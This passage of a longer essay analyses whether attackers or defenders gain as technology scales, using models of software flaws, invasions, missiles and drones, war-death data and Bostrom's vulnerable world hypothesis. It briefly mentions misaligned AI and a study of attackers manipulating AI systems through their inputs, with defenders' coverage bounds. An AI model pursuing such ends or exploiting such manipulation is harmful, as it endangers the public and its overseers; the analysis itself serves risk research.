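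The reply works when the searchers are likely to find the same weakness and someone can repair it in time. The first condition fails in Anderson's example of the million bugs, and the second fails for any weapon with no adequate defence against it.

The strike would also have to disable all 99 groups to prevent a response. If it had a 90% chance of disabling each group, independently of the rest, the chance of disabling all of them would be about 1 in 34,000. Large numbers therefore make it likely that some group would survive to respond, even if only a weak one. But if all the groups shared a weakness, the chance of disabling them all could be close to 90%.

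A rival that wants to rule must also leave itself enough power stations, factories and helpers to carry on afterwards. A destructive group doesn't have to, so it can use some attacks that would make no sense for a conqueror. However, destroying everything at once is likely to be harder than disabling a few important opponents.

### Slower ways to lose

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, several of which concern a gradual loss of influence. He thought the most important was a failure to align AI. If every clever system wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a good plan only for someone who wanted paperclips. Similarly, large organisations might be most effective when they pursue short-term targets that few people really value. Values may also drift from one generation to the next, but this worried him less because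 he was inclined to trust future people to judge for themselves.

His list includes two forms of persuasion. A simple ideology may spread more easily than a subtle one, in which case people with subtle values can't match its growth. And if an AI system does whatever its owner wants, an opponent can redirect it by changing the owner's mind. People could protect themselves by refusing to talk to strangers, but most would be miserable living that way.

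Recklessness is the exception on Christiano's list that bears most directly on destructive groups. Someone who doesn't mind the world ending can use powerful methods that risk ending it, while more cautious people have to do without them. Christiano still regarded strategy-stealing as a plausible default and the exceptions as problems to work on, though some of his readers thought the same list showed the assumption to be mostly false. His view is defensible against an opponent that wants wealth or power, because much of what such an opponent does is ordinary accumulation, but it is much weaker against one that wants destruction.

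In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values are a handicap in themselves. He supposed that people had solved the technical problem of alignment, so that everyone had equally capable AI systems working for them. A value system could still lose because of what it values. His main example is "locusts", agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

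Suppose that locusts and other agents are racing to settle the galaxies. The locusts might burn all of each galaxy they reach to travel 1% faster to the next. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something, even just to make paperclips, would refuse to do the same, so the locusts would reach each later galaxy first.

Carlsmith distinguishes competition with locusts from an ordinary arms race, which both sides would be glad to end by agreement. Locusts would not make such an agreement because they like the waste, and a destructive group resembles them in this respect.

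He also mentions more familiar handicaps. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, may stop to think about whether they are right, or may spend resources protecting fragile human beings. The success of liberal societies over the past hundred years does not reassure him, because he considers it too small a sample of the possible political systems. But he is worried about who will prevail over the very long term, and locusts would need enormous resources to prevail, which most destructive groups could never gather. These groups do share the locusts' lack of scruple and caution, which makes particular attacks easier without adding to their resources.

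### Shutting the rival down

The proof splits the majority into 99 groups, but the majority need not act that way. Its members can pool what they know, cut off the rival's money and computing power, and arrest anyone who helps it. This might reduce the rival's share to nothing, whereas copying the rival would leave it with 1%. Acting together is the best reply to the exceptions because it does not require capable actors to do anything a destroyer does. It also makes Lanchester's laws relevant again, because a group that has to defend itself must fight on the majority's terms.

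To act jointly against a destructive group, the other groups have to find it and also agree to share the cost of hunting it down. Suppose the hunt would cost 20 units of wealth, and each of the 99 other groups would gain one unit from the destructive group's disappearance. No group would pay for the hunt alone. If all of them contribute, each pays about 0.2 units and gains far more than it spends, but each would gain even more if the others paid for it. A majority that owns 99% of all wealth can therefore fail to spend even a small part of it on a common threat. How far cooperation can solve this problem depends as much on how the groups are connected as on how many there are.

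Carlsmith thinks the classic remedy for locusts is to prevent or constrain the competition. Authorities might forbid people to create locusts, or limit military build-ups and the settlement of space. He finds these measures frightening, because a body strong enough to enforce them could become tyrannical or stop a society from learning and changing. He compares such a body to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. Even so, he concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of this restraint, and notes that recipes for ruin might create a need for similar control.

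One commenter on Carlsmith's talk expects locusts to do less well. They put the chance that defence will have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and estimate that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is struck by how confidently people make such claims about wars that nobody has fought. The commenter also gives a more extreme example, in which a group with few resources triggers vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If that were possible, owning 99% of the universe would protect nobody unless the owners also policed the remaining 1%.

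## The case that the advantage changes with the scale of effort

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that when an attacker and a defender both double their efforts, the two changes often don't cancel out. In their models, rising effort on both sides first helps the attacker and then helps the defender. If this is right, people who think destruction is easier and people who think superior resources win may be describing different stages of the same contest.

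### Two measures of the balance

Both measures use the contest success function F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's.

The *ratio-for-success* is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would let the attacker expect a chosen level of success. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes 1/3 on this measure, so a higher number means that attack is easier.

The *success-from-a-ratio* is the success an attacker can expect when the defender spends R times as much as the attacker. If the defender spends D, this is F(D/R, D). For example, it might be the number of power stations an attacker could expect to disable if the defenders always spent ten times as much.

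Both measures depend on D, so they can change as spending grows even if neither side gets better at what it does. A wall along half a border achieves little, because attackers can walk round it, so the second half is worth far more than the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940. Cost was a significant reason France had not extended the line along the Belgian border. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it plausible that the defenders would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources, though nobody can test this.

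### Finding flaws in software

Their simplest model concerns *zero-days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about but the people who could fix them do not. A program contains N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one until none are left. An attacker who puts in A units of effort therefore finds min(N, A) flaws, the smaller of N and A. A defender who puts in D units finds and repairs min(N, D) flaws.

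The two sides search independently. The chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw the attacker finds is therefore the share of all flaws that the defender has missed, or (N − min(N, D)) / N. Multiplying this by the number of flaws the attacker finds gives:

expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker can expect 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 zero-days. The table shows how this number changes as effort grows.

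| Defender's effort | Expected zero-days if the attacker's effort is equal | Attacker's effort needed to expect one zero-day | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | impossible | none |

(The second and fourth columns agree because the chosen level of success is exactly one zero-day.)

The expected number of zero-days rises until each side has found half of the flaws, then falls to zero. At first the defender has found so few flaws that nearly every one the attacker discovers is a zero-day. Later the attacker finds more flaws, but the defender has already repaired most of them. At an effort of ten, the defender has reached *saturation*: it has covered the attack surface (every point at which someone could attack) as fully as it can.

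If a small group has an effort of 1 and the strong defenders it faces have an effort of 9, the group can expect 1 × 1/10 = 0.1 zero-days.

The assumption that every unit of effort finds a new flaw favours the defender. Suppose instead that testers search at random and often find flaws they already know, so that the defender misses a share e^(−D/N) of the flaws. With equal efforts, expected zero-days still peak at 2.5, but at an effort of about 7 on each side. An effort of 10 leaves about 2.3, and it takes an effort of 30 to bring the number below 0.5. The small group can now expect about 0.4 zero-days instead of 0.1. The number of zero-days still rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe also found when they allowed for diminishing returns, but the defender never quite reaches saturation.

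The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders' searches for flaws barely hinder attackers, because the two sides rarely find the same ones. The model's results match his conclusion when effort is low, and differ from it only when defenders search far more thoroughly.

### Holding a front

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a land invasion. The attacker can strike at any of several points along a front, and the defender doesn't know which. The defender therefore spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker packs as many as possible into a few places.

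An attacker needs a larger force than the defender at the point of attack to break through, because advancing troops are more exposed than troops behind cover. A long-standing rule of thumb is that the attacker needs a three-to-one advantage. Beyond a certain number, troops crowded into one place get in one another's way.

When both armies are small, the defending line is thin everywhere and the attacker breaks through easily. As both grow, the attacker can strike in more places but can't pack more troops into each, while the defending line thickens. In one version of the model, there are ten points, each army can fit at most one unit at each point, and each defender can hold off two attackers. With equal armies of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, the number of attacking units that get through is 0.8, 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0. The defender is therefore safe with five units, half the ten it would need to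 fill every point.

In real invasions, reinforcements arrive and some stretches of a border are easier to hold than others. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable adjustments for such complications leave the pattern intact, and that Stephen Biddle and colleagues had already found it in 1991 using a model with several dozen parameters. They also see the same effects in the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies used a disinformation campaign to make the German army guard many possible landing sites, and congestion on Sword Beach suggests that the Allies were close to the point where concentrating more troops would stop helping. With much larger armies on both sides, the Germans might have held every plausible site.

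### Four conditions

The two models share four features, which together are enough to produce the pattern, although it could also arise without them:

1. **Local defensive superiority.** If the defender covers a point as fully as possible, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
2. **Saturation.** With enough investment, the defender can cover every point that fully.
3. **Exploitable gaps.** At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to cover at least one point much better than the defender does.
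4. **Total success that depends on local successes.** An attacker who achieves almost nothing at every point achieves almost nothing overall, while a real success at one point counts for something.

With no investment, the attacker achieves nothing. As investment grows, the attacker can succeed through gaps in the defence. Once the defender has fully protected every point, the attacker fails.

This reasoning is sound, but it helps only where its conditions hold. Nielsen's "dominant" recipes for ruin would violate the condition of local defensive superiority, because no amount of protection at the target would stop them. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks and various forms of terrorism to future work.

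### Missiles and drones

Missile defence probably fails the saturation condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a model by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress in which an attacker fires A missiles at a ship and the defender fires D interceptors, divided evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P. A missile gets through only if all D/A interceptors aimed at it fail, which has a probability of (1 − P)^(D/A). If a missile that gets through hits the ship with probability Q, then:

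expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose that ten missiles face 20 interceptors, two for each missile. Each interceptor has a probability P = 0.5 of stopping its missile, and a missile that gets through has a probability Q = 0.8 of hitting its target. The attacker can expect 0.8 × 10 × 0.25 = 2 hits. If both sides double their numbers, each missile is as likely to hit as before, but there are twice as many missiles, so the attacker can expect four hits. To keep the number at two, the defender would have to fire 60 interceptors, three times as many as at first.

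Saturation would require enough interceptors around the ship to block every path an incoming missile could take. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because the interceptors would interfere with one another and might even collide. They therefore expect growth in missile numbers on both sides to favour the attacker at every level.

This doesn't mean a small attacker would win. If one missile faced all 20 interceptors, its chance of hitting would be about 1 in 1.3 million, assuming the interceptors fail independently. The formula shows which way the balance moves when both sides grow together, but a destructive group may be unable to grow.

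Swarms of armed drones are similar in that defensive drones would also try to destroy attackers before they reached a target, but drones can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several opponents one after another, so a large enough swarm might fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible, though far from certain, that growing swarms would first help attackers and later defenders. They assume that the main defence is another swarm. If guns or other weapons provided most of the defence, the number of drones would be a much poorer guide to which side had the advantage.

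### When both sides find the same flaws

The flaw model assumes that each side finds flaws independently of the other. In practice, both may find the same flaws because they use the same tools or notice the easiest flaws first. This overlap helps the defender, because repairing a flaw makes it useless to the attacker, while the attacker's discovery of a flaw doesn't prevent the defender from repairing it.

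Suppose each side finds five of the ten flaws. If they search independently, the attacker can expect 2.5 zero-days. If the defender is certain to find half of the attacker's flaws too, and the rest overlap only by chance, the expected number falls to 1.25. If both sides find the same five, it falls to zero, even though half of the flaws remain undiscovered.

Overlap matters most when one side searches much harder. If everyone found flaws in the same order, the defender would only have to stay ahead of the attacker, not find every flaw. In Anderson's example, Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy, so if they found bugs in the same order, he would reach Paddy's bug within the first hour of the year.

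Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the flaws found by highly optimised tools might overlap more than those found by human testers, which could offset the early advantage that better tools give attackers. But attackers might also deliberately search where they expect defenders not to look. If each side found five flaws and none overlapped, all five of the attacker's would be zero-days. Using the same tool doesn't guarantee overlap either, since repeated passes by a single AI model often found different bugs in *HoF-Bench* (2026).

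### When one success is enough

The number of zero-days is the right measure for an attacker who benefits from each one, such as a spy agency that wants access to many computers. A destructive group may need only one, so the better measure is its chance of having at least one, which falls much more slowly than the number.

With ten flaws and equal efforts of 8, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker finds has dropped from its peak of 2.5 to 1.6, but the chance of at least one is still about 98%. The attacker has none only if both sides find exactly the same eight flaws, and there are 45 possible sets of eight. The chance is 90% at an effort of 9 and zero at 10, so almost all of the improvement comes from the last step.

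A weak attacker's chance of having a zero-day falls more steadily as the defender finds more flaws. For a group that can find only one flaw, the chance is 80% when the defender has found two, 50% when it has found five, and 10% when it has found nine. Finding only some of the flaws therefore helps the defender a good deal against a group with few resources, but very little against an equally capable attacker that needs only one success.

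The chance of a breach depends on both the size of an effort and how fast defenders detect an attack compared with how fast attackers get past each defence. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a small change in this relative speed is equivalent to an exponential change in the number of attacks.

Suppose that an attack has to pass ten defences without detection, with an independent 50% chance of passing each. About one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If faster tools raise the chance at each defence to 60%, about one in 165 succeeds, which helps the attacker as much as making six times as many attempts.

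### New flaws and slow repairs

Garfinkel and Dafoe's models have a single round, in which both sides invest once and no new flaws appear. The two researchers guessed that adding more rounds would usually not change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth. Their software model also assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds.

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues drop these assumptions in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026). In their model, new flaws keep appearing, and the defender has to discover each one and then repair it, one flaw at a time. Attackers exploiting a flaw attract others. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the crowd of attackers grows more slowly than both the defender's discovery rate and its effective repair rate, which is the rate at which it can repair flaws minus the rate at which new ones appear.

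In one example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, while discovery runs at 0.25 and effective repair at 0.20. Attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. Cosandal and colleagues then double the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others, along with the rates of discovery and repair. Effective repair rises to 1.20, but attackers now grow at 0.55, faster than discovery at 0.50. The average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite, because a few flaws stay hidden long enough to attract enormous numbers of exploits.

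This result, which looks like a serious problem for the idea that growth on both sides eventually helps the defender, depends on holding fixed the rate at which attackers finish and leave. The growth rate is the rate at which each attacker attracts others minus that leaving rate. The example doubles the first from 0.40 to 0.80 and leaves the second at 0.25, so the growth rate more than triples. If the leaving rate also doubled, the growth rate would be 0.30, and the same formula would give about 6.6 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. The average also stays finite in another version of the model, in which attackers gradually lose interest.

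The example shows that "doubling both sides" is ambiguous when a contest has several speeds, and that discovery and repair are separate tasks, but not that faster technology favours attackers in general. Cosandal and colleagues prove that a defender with a fixed total capacity for the two tasks does best when the rate of discovery equals the effective rate of repair. A defender who finds every flaw but repairs only half of them is still far from saturation.

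### Very unequal effort

Most destructive groups have far fewer resources than their opponents, so equal effort is seldom relevant. In the flaw model, the outcome then depends on the share of flaws the defender has found, and the ratio of the two efforts may matter surprisingly little.

In Anderson's example, Brian's great advantage in effort helps him little because the program is so large. He finds only 1% of its bugs, so under the formula Paddy can expect 0.99 zero-days. In the earlier example, the defenders work only nine times as hard as the small group, but they have found 90% of the flaws, so the group can expect only 0.1 zero-days.

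The invasion model has a similar implication. A defender needs five units of troops to stop an attacker with one unit on a front of ten points, and 50 units to stop the same attacker on a front of 100 points. The number of troops needed for full protection depends on how much there is to protect, so a defender who is much wealthier than the attacker may still be unable to field enough. Once the defender has enough, however, a larger attacking army would not break through either.

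Capable actors also have to spend their resources on defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects to applying the result to companies on these grounds, since an attacker who invests something has an advantage over a defender who invests nothing. In the flaw model, if the defender makes no effort, every flaw the attacker finds is a zero-day. A rich society may therefore contain many organisations still at the stage where added effort helps the attacker most.

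Attackers may also respond to a defender who does invest. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models attackers who use AI both to strengthen their own attacks and to weaken the defender's tools. They gain more from weakening those tools when there is more defence to weaken, so an early advantage for the defender can shrink as its own spending grows. The flaw model leaves this out, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whatever the attacker does. Bono's assumption seems more realistic for tools that detect suspicious behaviour, which attackers can learn to evade, than for repairs that remove the flaw.

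### When technology enlarges the attack surface

Technology can create a new form of conflict, change how effective each side's efforts are, or increase the amount of effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, argue that the last of these is the easiest to foresee. New kinds of weapon call for new tactics, which people discover partly by trial and error. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance towards defence.

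Garfinkel and Dafoe regard AI tools that find software flaws as largely a change in quantity, since the tools let both sides find more flaws. On this view, the tools may help attackers at first but defenders later. The security expert Bruce Schneier has suggested that defenders will eventually be able to find and repair every flaw in a piece of software. Garfinkel and Dafoe add the condition that defenders must find and repair flaws faster than new ones appear.

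If the small group still finds one flaw and the defenders still find nine, but the program grows from ten flaws to 20, the formula's expected number of zero-days rises from 0.1 to 0.55. With 100 flaws it rises to 0.91, close to the 1 expected if the defenders had found nothing. If the number of flaws and the efforts of both sides all double, expected zero-days double too, as hits do in the missile formula. The later advantage for defenders therefore appears only if their effort grows faster than the surface they protect.

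Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study this problem for AI systems, which attackers can manipulate through what the systems read, in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. They first consider a fixed list of N possible attacks. Suppose that in each round of testing the defender finds any given attack that still works with probability at least ε, that every repair is effective, and that later updates don't undo repairs. The defender will then eventually cover the whole list, and the probability that any attack still works after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t.

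With 1,000 possible attacks and ε = 0.01, 1,152 rounds are enough for a 99% chance of complete coverage. With a million attacks, 1,843 rounds are enough, so a list 1,000 times longer needs only 60% more rounds. This assumes that ε stays the same. If testers have to divide the same effort among 1,000 times as many attacks, ε may fall by a factor of 1,000, and the number of rounds would rise accordingly.

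The list of attacks may also never stop growing, because an AI system that accepts longer inputs is open to attacks that would not have fitted into shorter ones. Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender can still cover each attack eventually, even if it never finishes covering them all. For example, a defender who deals with one attack per round from an endless list will reach each one, but infinitely many will always remain. The defender is still exposed if attackers can already use some of those.

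Defenders can keep up by using what they learn at one point of attack to protect others. Bono considers an organisation with several attack surfaces, such as email and servers, and a fixed capacity to process warning signs. Suppose that with one surface, an extra unit of attacking effort has a fifth as much effect as an extra unit of defensive effort. With 20 surfaces and no sharing of warnings between them, the attacker's unit has four times as much effect as the defender's. If warnings from one surface are 20% as useful on each of the others, the ratio falls to about 0.8, and if they are fully useful everywhere, it returns to a fifth.

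With full sharing, adding surfaces does not change this ratio, but it still raises the chance that at least one surface fails.

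## The case that the balance seldom changes for long

Some people doubt that new technology gives either side a lasting advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) draws evidence for this view from war, computing and biology. In each field, technology advanced enormously, but the damage people did to one another did not grow in proportion.

### War, computing and biology

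Tabarrok's main evidence is a chart of war deaths per head from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. Wars killed a similar share of humanity in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and aircraft. Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* puts the rate, read off an earlier version of the chart, at about 150 deaths per 100,000 people for the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, 90 for the First World War, 200 for the Second and 2 for the year 2000.

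The data come from the political scientist Peter Brecke, who catalogued political conflicts that killed at least 32 people in a year and tried to include deaths from disease and starvation. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) explains that his record is incomplete, especially for early centuries and places outside Europe. Where Brecke found no death toll, Our World in Data enters 32. These gaps probably make the early centuries look more peaceful than they were, so they could hide a long-run fall in the death rate.

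Brecke's catalogue stops in 2000, but the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden publishes a yearly count. It recorded 244,600 deaths in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024, according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026). There were 65 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since the series began in 1946. The deaths come to about 3 per 100,000 people, counting only those caused directly by the violence. Even after this steep rise, the rate is far below its historical peaks.

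Tabarrok next considers computing, which has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Terrorists and loners now carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had produced in total by then. Viruses and ransomware still do damage, but they have not threatened a large share of the internet's economic value. American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly as fast as the online economy. One reader objected that the public knows too little about states' cyber operations to judge the balance.

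The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, but Tabarrok sees no matching change in biological attacks. This is his weakest example, because sequencing reads DNA rather than making it.

He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has a heavy burden of proof. He thinks AI will transform society much as the industrial revolution did, but will not enable small terrorist groups to take down the internet or destroy countries. He accepts that there may be a threshold ahead that does not appear in the record.

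### How defenders might catch up

Tabarrok suggests that the balance is stable because every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore also endangers the people who use it.

Another explanation compares defence with the market for oil. In the early 2000s, many books and films predicted that shrinking oil supplies would bring down civilisation. Prices rose as forecast, reaching a record in 2008, but civilisation did not collapse. High prices encouraged people to find new sources and substitutes, which the forecasters had not taken into account. For example, if oil rises from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics manufacturer that can replace each barrel with $150 worth of vegetable oil pays only $50 more.

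Defenders respond to easier or cheaper attacks in a similar way. The more a new weapon could destroy, the more it is worth spending to stop it. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot at an American president, so the Secret Service bought armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the ships it saved.

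A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a company with no protection would expect to lose L million dollars a year to attacks, and each $1 million it spends on protection halves the loss. If it spends D million, its total cost is D + L × 2^(−D). The table gives the spending that minimises this total.

| Expected loss without protection | Best spending on protection | Expected loss that remains |
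|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2.8 million | $1.4 million |
| $100 million | $6.1 million | $1.4 million |
| $1 billion | $9.4 million | $1.4 million |

The threat grows a hundredfold, but the remaining loss stays the same. The company keeps buying protection until another dollar would save less than a dollar, and it always reaches that point at the same level of loss.

The model depends on the assumption that protection keeps working as the threat grows, which pessimists dispute. If no amount of spending could prevent more than half of the loss, the company in the last row would still lose at least $500 million a year. The price mechanism gives people a reason to look for a defence, but it can't guarantee that one exists.

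### Why deaths are a poor measure

Even where the mechanism works, it restores the outcome but not necessarily the balance. In the table, attacks become far more dangerous and the company spends over three times as much, but its losses stay the same, so a record of losses alone would not show that anything had changed.

In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe raises a related objection to the war data. A worldwide death rate doesn't directly measure the balance between particular opponents. The theory predicts more wars when attack is easy but longer wars when defence is easy, and a long war can kill more people. Defenders had a great advantage for much of the First World War, which was one of the deadliest wars in the data. The death rate may depend less on weapons than on how many losses a country will accept before it makes peace.

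O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land. He is 99% confident that the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1%. This may mean conquest has become easier, but better transport and administration could also explain the increase.

Technology has shifted the balance in particular kinds of conflict. Ben Stewart points out in a comment on Tabarrok's post that castles favoured defenders until cannons could break them, and that machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders until tanks arrived. These shifts eventually ended, although castles were useful for centuries.

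Encryption is a harder case for Tabarrok because the change has lasted. During the Second World War, teams of experts could break important enemy codes. Today anyone can download encryption that no government is known to be able to break directly. Without this shift towards defence, people would have put much less of their business online, and criminals might still have stolen a similar share of it. So a steady share of losses can't show that the balance stayed the same.

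The war chart also makes death rates look steadier than they were, because its vertical axis is logarithmic and each equal step upwards multiplies the rate by the same amount. The World Economic Forum's *War is killing fewer people than ever before* (2015) points out that the fall in the twentieth century is sharper than it appears. The range that Tabarrok describes as stable includes annual rates of both 2 and 200 deaths per 100,000 people. In a world of eight billion people, those rates mean 160,000 and 16 million deaths a year.

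O'Keefe also argued that the worst conflicts had become deadlier since 1600. A reader replied that earlier wars could be just as destructive locally but happened at different times, while the world wars involved much of the planet at once. The reader cited the English Civil War, which by one estimate killed 4.5% of the population but hardly affected the global death rate. After another reader argued that a few extreme wars are too little evidence for a trend, O'Keefe said he had moved significantly away from his original argument.

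### When recovery comes too late

O'Keefe's more important objection, which does not depend on any trend, is that an attacker needs an advantage only for long enough to win. Many states have conquered or eradicated others, and the conquerors' later loss of advantage would not have comforted the victims. One of Tabarrok's readers says that better logistics gave the Mongols a 60-year lead, and that the real question is how long the balance takes to recover and what happens meanwhile.

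Oil users survived the years it took to find substitutes, but defenders against a fast attack may not have that time. Another reader suggested that some delays in defence may stay fixed, for example because people have to approve a response. If defenders always need ten days to respond, a technology that makes both sides ten times faster at everything else lets attackers do ten times as much damage before the response begins.

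Defenders also learn from attacks that fail or do limited harm. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* notes that people usually make technologies safer by deploying early versions and correcting what goes wrong, and argues that this isn't really possible with technologies that could be catastrophic. Survivors can prepare for a second attack if the first successful one kills one person in 1,000, but if it kills everyone, nobody is left to invest in defence, however large the return might be.

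### The nuclear exception

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which the balance changed and defence did not restore it. More than 80 years after the first ones, no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. Societies have survived mainly because few states can build the weapons and because those states fear retaliation.

The writer gwern, commenting on Tabarrok's post, points out that the war chart contains no full-scale nuclear war and could not be used to foresee the worst weapons that physics allows. He mentions salted bombs, which would spread long-lasting radioactive contamination, and a bomb of several gigatons, hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He says there is no serious scientific doubt that such weapons could be built for a modest share of a country's GDP. He thinks nobody has built them because sane people have no use for them.

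Human restraint is weak evidence in this case. Billions of people have lived without destroying the world, but gwern estimates that fewer than ten states have been in a position even to consider weapons that could do so. A reader of O'Keefe's reply said more bluntly that the defence so far has consisted of convincing people not to use them. O'Keefe answered that defence still matters because people have to stop others from seizing control of existing weapons.

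The decades without nuclear war are reassuring only where the weapons stay scarce and their owners want to survive. Retaliation may not deter a destructive group, so scarcity would be the main protection against one. If some future weapon were equally destructive but cheap to make, we could learn very little about its risks from those decades.

### Attacks that war records leave out

Tabarrok's point that attackers must also defend themselves applies to states, which want something to remain after a war. Wei Dai, another commenter, observed that it doesn't apply to someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon, because that person has nothing to protect. David Manheim concluded that if the need for self-defence is why the balance between states has been stable, people should worry more about biological weapons. O'Keefe applies the same reasoning to AI systems that no longer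 need human workers.

The war data also exclude many of the attacks that matter most here. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack killed fewer people than Brecke's threshold of 32, and Breivik killed more than 32 but was not an organised group, which the data also require. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, or about 0.05 per 100,000 of the world's population. The world wars reach 90 and 200 on the same scale, so terrorism could become ten times as deadly without visibly changing the chart.

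The closest category in the Uppsala data is one-sided violence, in which states or organised groups kill civilians. Rustad (2026) reports in *Conflict trends* that it killed 76,500 people in 2025, up from 14,200 in 2024, and that a record number of actors took part. But the war in Sudan accounts for the increase, which is therefore better evidence about a struggle over a country than about small groups that want ruin. States and armed movements account for most of these deaths, and the totals don't separate killings by motive.

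Ben Stewart therefore accepts that a shift in the balance may have little effect on how often states fight, but he still expects it to matter for terrorism. He gives the example of improvised explosives, which are cheap but can cause great damage or force defenders to spend heavily. Another commenter noted that rapid-fire guns let one American attacker kill far more people in a given time than before. Both kinds of weapon could help lone attackers even if armies had adapted to them completely.

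### What survivors can infer

Nobody can look back on the end of their own civilisation. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations each face a 1% chance of ruin every year. After 600 years, about two would remain, compared with about 940 if the yearly chance were 0.01%. In either case, historians in every surviving civilisation would find that nothing had ever destroyed it.

People disagree about how much survivors should learn from their survival. On one view, survival is strong evidence of low risk, because it is about 400 times as likely in the safer case. On another, survival doesn't help tell the two cases apart, because only survivors can ask the question. Tabarrok's argument applies to ruin, as opposed to ordinary wars, only if something like the first view is right.

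Even without this difficulty, the relevant records are short. If a particular kind of attack had a 26% chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in ten years. There would be the same chance of seeing no nuclear war in 80 years if the yearly risk were 3.7%, a rate that would make such a war almost certain within a century. These figures assume a constant risk, and a new technology might raise it.

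Smaller disasters are more informative, because people survive to record them. If the severity of attacks varies smoothly, a world close to ruin should have seen many attacks that killed a few per cent of humanity. The absence of such attacks is therefore some evidence that the world is not close to ruin. This evidence is much weaker if the danger comes from a weapon that does almost nothing until someone gets it to work.

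## How many destructive actors there are, and how many get caught

A weapon that does almost nothing until someone gets it to work is dangerous only if somebody wants to use it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers how few such people it would take to ruin a civilisation. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he hypothesises that the urn contains at least one.

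### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found a much easier way to make one, such as sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

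If a nuclear bomb could have been made from glass, metal and batteries, Szilard could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. A ban on nuclear research would have made people wonder what the government was hiding, and nobody could have collected all the materials in the world. Eventually any inventive science student could have destroyed a city. Bostrom expects that some people would have done so, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity.

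Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even at a high cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable group of this kind, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He has not measured this number and bases it on his judgement of how much human character varies.

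The full hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from preparing serious crimes, no institution reliably solves global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Humanity could survive that. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. (His remedies include much closer surveillance.)

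A more harmful weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction. If the same team could spend the year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, he would expect civilisation to end within a few years.

### People, attempts and successes

Where one success is enough, a simple formula gives the risk:

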